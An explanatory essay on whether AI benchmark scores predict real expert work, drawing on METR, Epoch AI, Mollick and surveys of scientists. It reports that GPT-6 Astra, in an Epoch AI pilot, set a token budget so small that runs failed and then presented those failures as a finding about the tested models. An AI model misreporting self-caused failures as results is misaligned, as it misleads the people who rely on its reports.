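AI judges are poor substitutes for experts on some work. In Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automatic judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models, so models can learn part of this judgment. But the scientists tended to favour ideas that resembled their own and to value probability over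 novelty, and a model trained on their ratings may pick up those preferences too.

### Hard-to-score tasks and the role of checkability

METR also tried tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

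These results fit the view that AI is strongest where training can use checkable answers, but they could also be due to clear instructions or to how much background a task supplies. METR chose software tasks that were self-contained and well specified as well as easy to mark. Designing a useful test requires knowing what METR has already tried and what its researchers need, and a model might fail for lack of that knowledge even if a program could mark the design perfectly.

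Models have also improved at work that is harder to score automatically. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can presumably meet a minimum standard without being useful to METR's staff, however. Skills learned on checkable tasks may have carried over, or developers may have found other ways to train judgment. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-score tasks to remain difficult to establish, so it is hard to say whether the gap is widening or closing.

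Some checkable tasks haven't seen the same rapid progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without using outside tools. A program computes the score, so if checkability alone were enough, progress should have sped up there too. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories haven't focused their training on this unusual set-up, though it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

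OpenAI's results with its own agents are a stronger warning. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported OpenAI's figures in November. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Code is among the easiest kinds of work to check, and laboratories have trained heavily on it, so something else must have made those tasks hard. It may have been the size of the existing software or the number of parts that had to work together.

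The same agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By the formula above, a model with a 27-hour horizon and β = 1 should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. The figures may not come from the same model, and the definition of success may differ, but the gap is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated horizons at 80% success and found that METR-style figures were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those in Google's. Naam had to infer some of the METR-style figures from models' scores on other benchmarks, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. They still suggest that a model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do most jobs that take a person three days.

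### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI tested models on work its employees do regularly, such as data analysis, graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described the results in October. Each task had a list of requirements that a human employee's work would also have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

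A model can score 65% and complete far fewer than 65% of the tasks. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. To complete half of such tasks, it would need about a 93% chance of meeting each requirement. Real requirements aren't independent, and a model may meet mostly the easy ones, but the example shows why work can be good in many respects and still need revision. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the models' output on every task.

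The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. This conclusion would have been wrong even with perfect arithmetic, because the experiment's set-up caused the failures. On a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart crammed with information.

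Newer models didn't change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general index, and none met the standard for employees. But the test leaves out at least one success, a basic chart-making task that Epoch AI had removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models master, the average score will understate how much of its work AI can do. The test also covers only one organization, whose work is unusually close to what AI developers do.

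### Mollick's trial of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultants' experiment, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on a wider range of work in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He asked whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and answered "almost".

Mollick asked the model to turn a USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this, so the model studied the software of two existing apps to learn how to control the lights, knob and joystick. It then wrote six games, which worked on the first try. He also told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. It considered 22 ideas, then proposed a service that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before the projects went out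 to bid. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 local governments.

Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had submitted the plan at the end of a semester. But he stopped the experiment before the service had any customers, so it shows that the model can plan a business but doesn't test whether it can run one. The model estimated a 20–40% chance of success.

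The model's weaknesses were clearest when Mollick asked it to create a fun version of a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was an accurate but joyless 15-week course with tests. After Mollick complained, the model made a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of the poems' rhythm and wording without considering what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes after Mollick pointed it out, but found none of them on its own. The final site covered 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors in it.

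This is one user's account. Mollick chose the tasks himself, and no human team did the same work for comparison. He wasn't sure whether the problems came from the model, his instructions or a difference in taste. Still, the pattern resembles Epoch AI's token-budget error, in which the model also carried out a bad plan competently without detecting that it was bad. Checkability explains only part of Mollick's results. Whether a keyboard game works can be checked, but the model also did expert-level work on a business plan and a literature course, which no program can mark.

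### Why one weak step can limit a whole job

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI speeds up quantitative and computational work, physical experiments and checking hold up more of the research process.

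Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests them all. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses but not the number of experiments, the laboratory adds 120 untested hypotheses a year to its backlog. It can still gain by testing the best ten of each month's 20, but only if someone can tell which ones are best. A growing backlog therefore doesn't prove that AI has failed to help. The survey also measured scientists' impressions rather than discoveries.

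The effect on speed has a formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction f of a job s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If 80% of a job becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the whole job would be only five times faster. The surveyed scientists had a much smaller speed-up of about 1.2, doing a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours.

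A weak step can limit quality in a similar way. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must succeed. An AI system that does nine of them correctly 99% of the time and the tenth 50% of the time completes the job about 46% of the time. Making the nine strong steps perfect would raise this only to 50%, while improving the weak one to 90% would raise it to 82%. A system can therefore get much better at what it already does well without completing the job much more often.

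People can do the steps that AI does poorly, and they seem to divide work with AI partly in this way. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an Anthropic analysis of 207,049 research sessions, which found that scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, and not on the problems they called hardest. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up to have the output clarified,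 checked or revised, and they did so more often when a request needed greater expertise.

AI can save much more time on a job that consists almost entirely of one measurable task. In a METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those randomly assigned to use Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

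The best evidence against a severe bottleneck comes from AI research itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't examine this claim closely, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. But the finding is compatible with Amdahl's law, which limits the speed-up according to the share of work AI leaves untouched. A twofold speed-up requires AI to affect at least half the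 work, and the untouched share shrinks as models learn new steps. AI research also takes place largely inside computers, whereas a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow.

### What an exam result says about a machine

Employers rely on exams because a person who passes one usually has other useful abilities. Someone who passes a bar exam can almost certainly notice that a client is confused, remember last week's meeting and ask a colleague for help. The exam doesn't test these abilities because nearly all candidates have them, so testing them would hardly separate strong candidates from weak ones. An exam designed for people can therefore leave out abilities that an AI system lacks.

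Even a strong correlation between exam results and job performance in people is not direct evidence of the same link in AI systems, because people and AI systems acquire their skills differently. In one capability profile, GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination hardly any healthy adult would show. Preparing for a test can also weaken the link. Hong and colleagues compare models trained for a benchmark to a high-school student whose teachers teach to the SAT, the American college admissions test. The student's score may rise more than the skills it is supposed to indicate.

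A model's results on one test give some evidence of how well it will do related work. In September, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The best model at mathematics was thus close to the best at software engineering. But software engineering benchmarks, like mathematics tests, have clear instructions and checkable answers, so this result doesn't show that the same model could manage a software team.

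Failing a test can mislead in the same way. An adult who couldn't read a clock would probably struggle to organize other people's appointments. A model with the same weakness could still manage a calendar well, because calendar software stores times as numbers.
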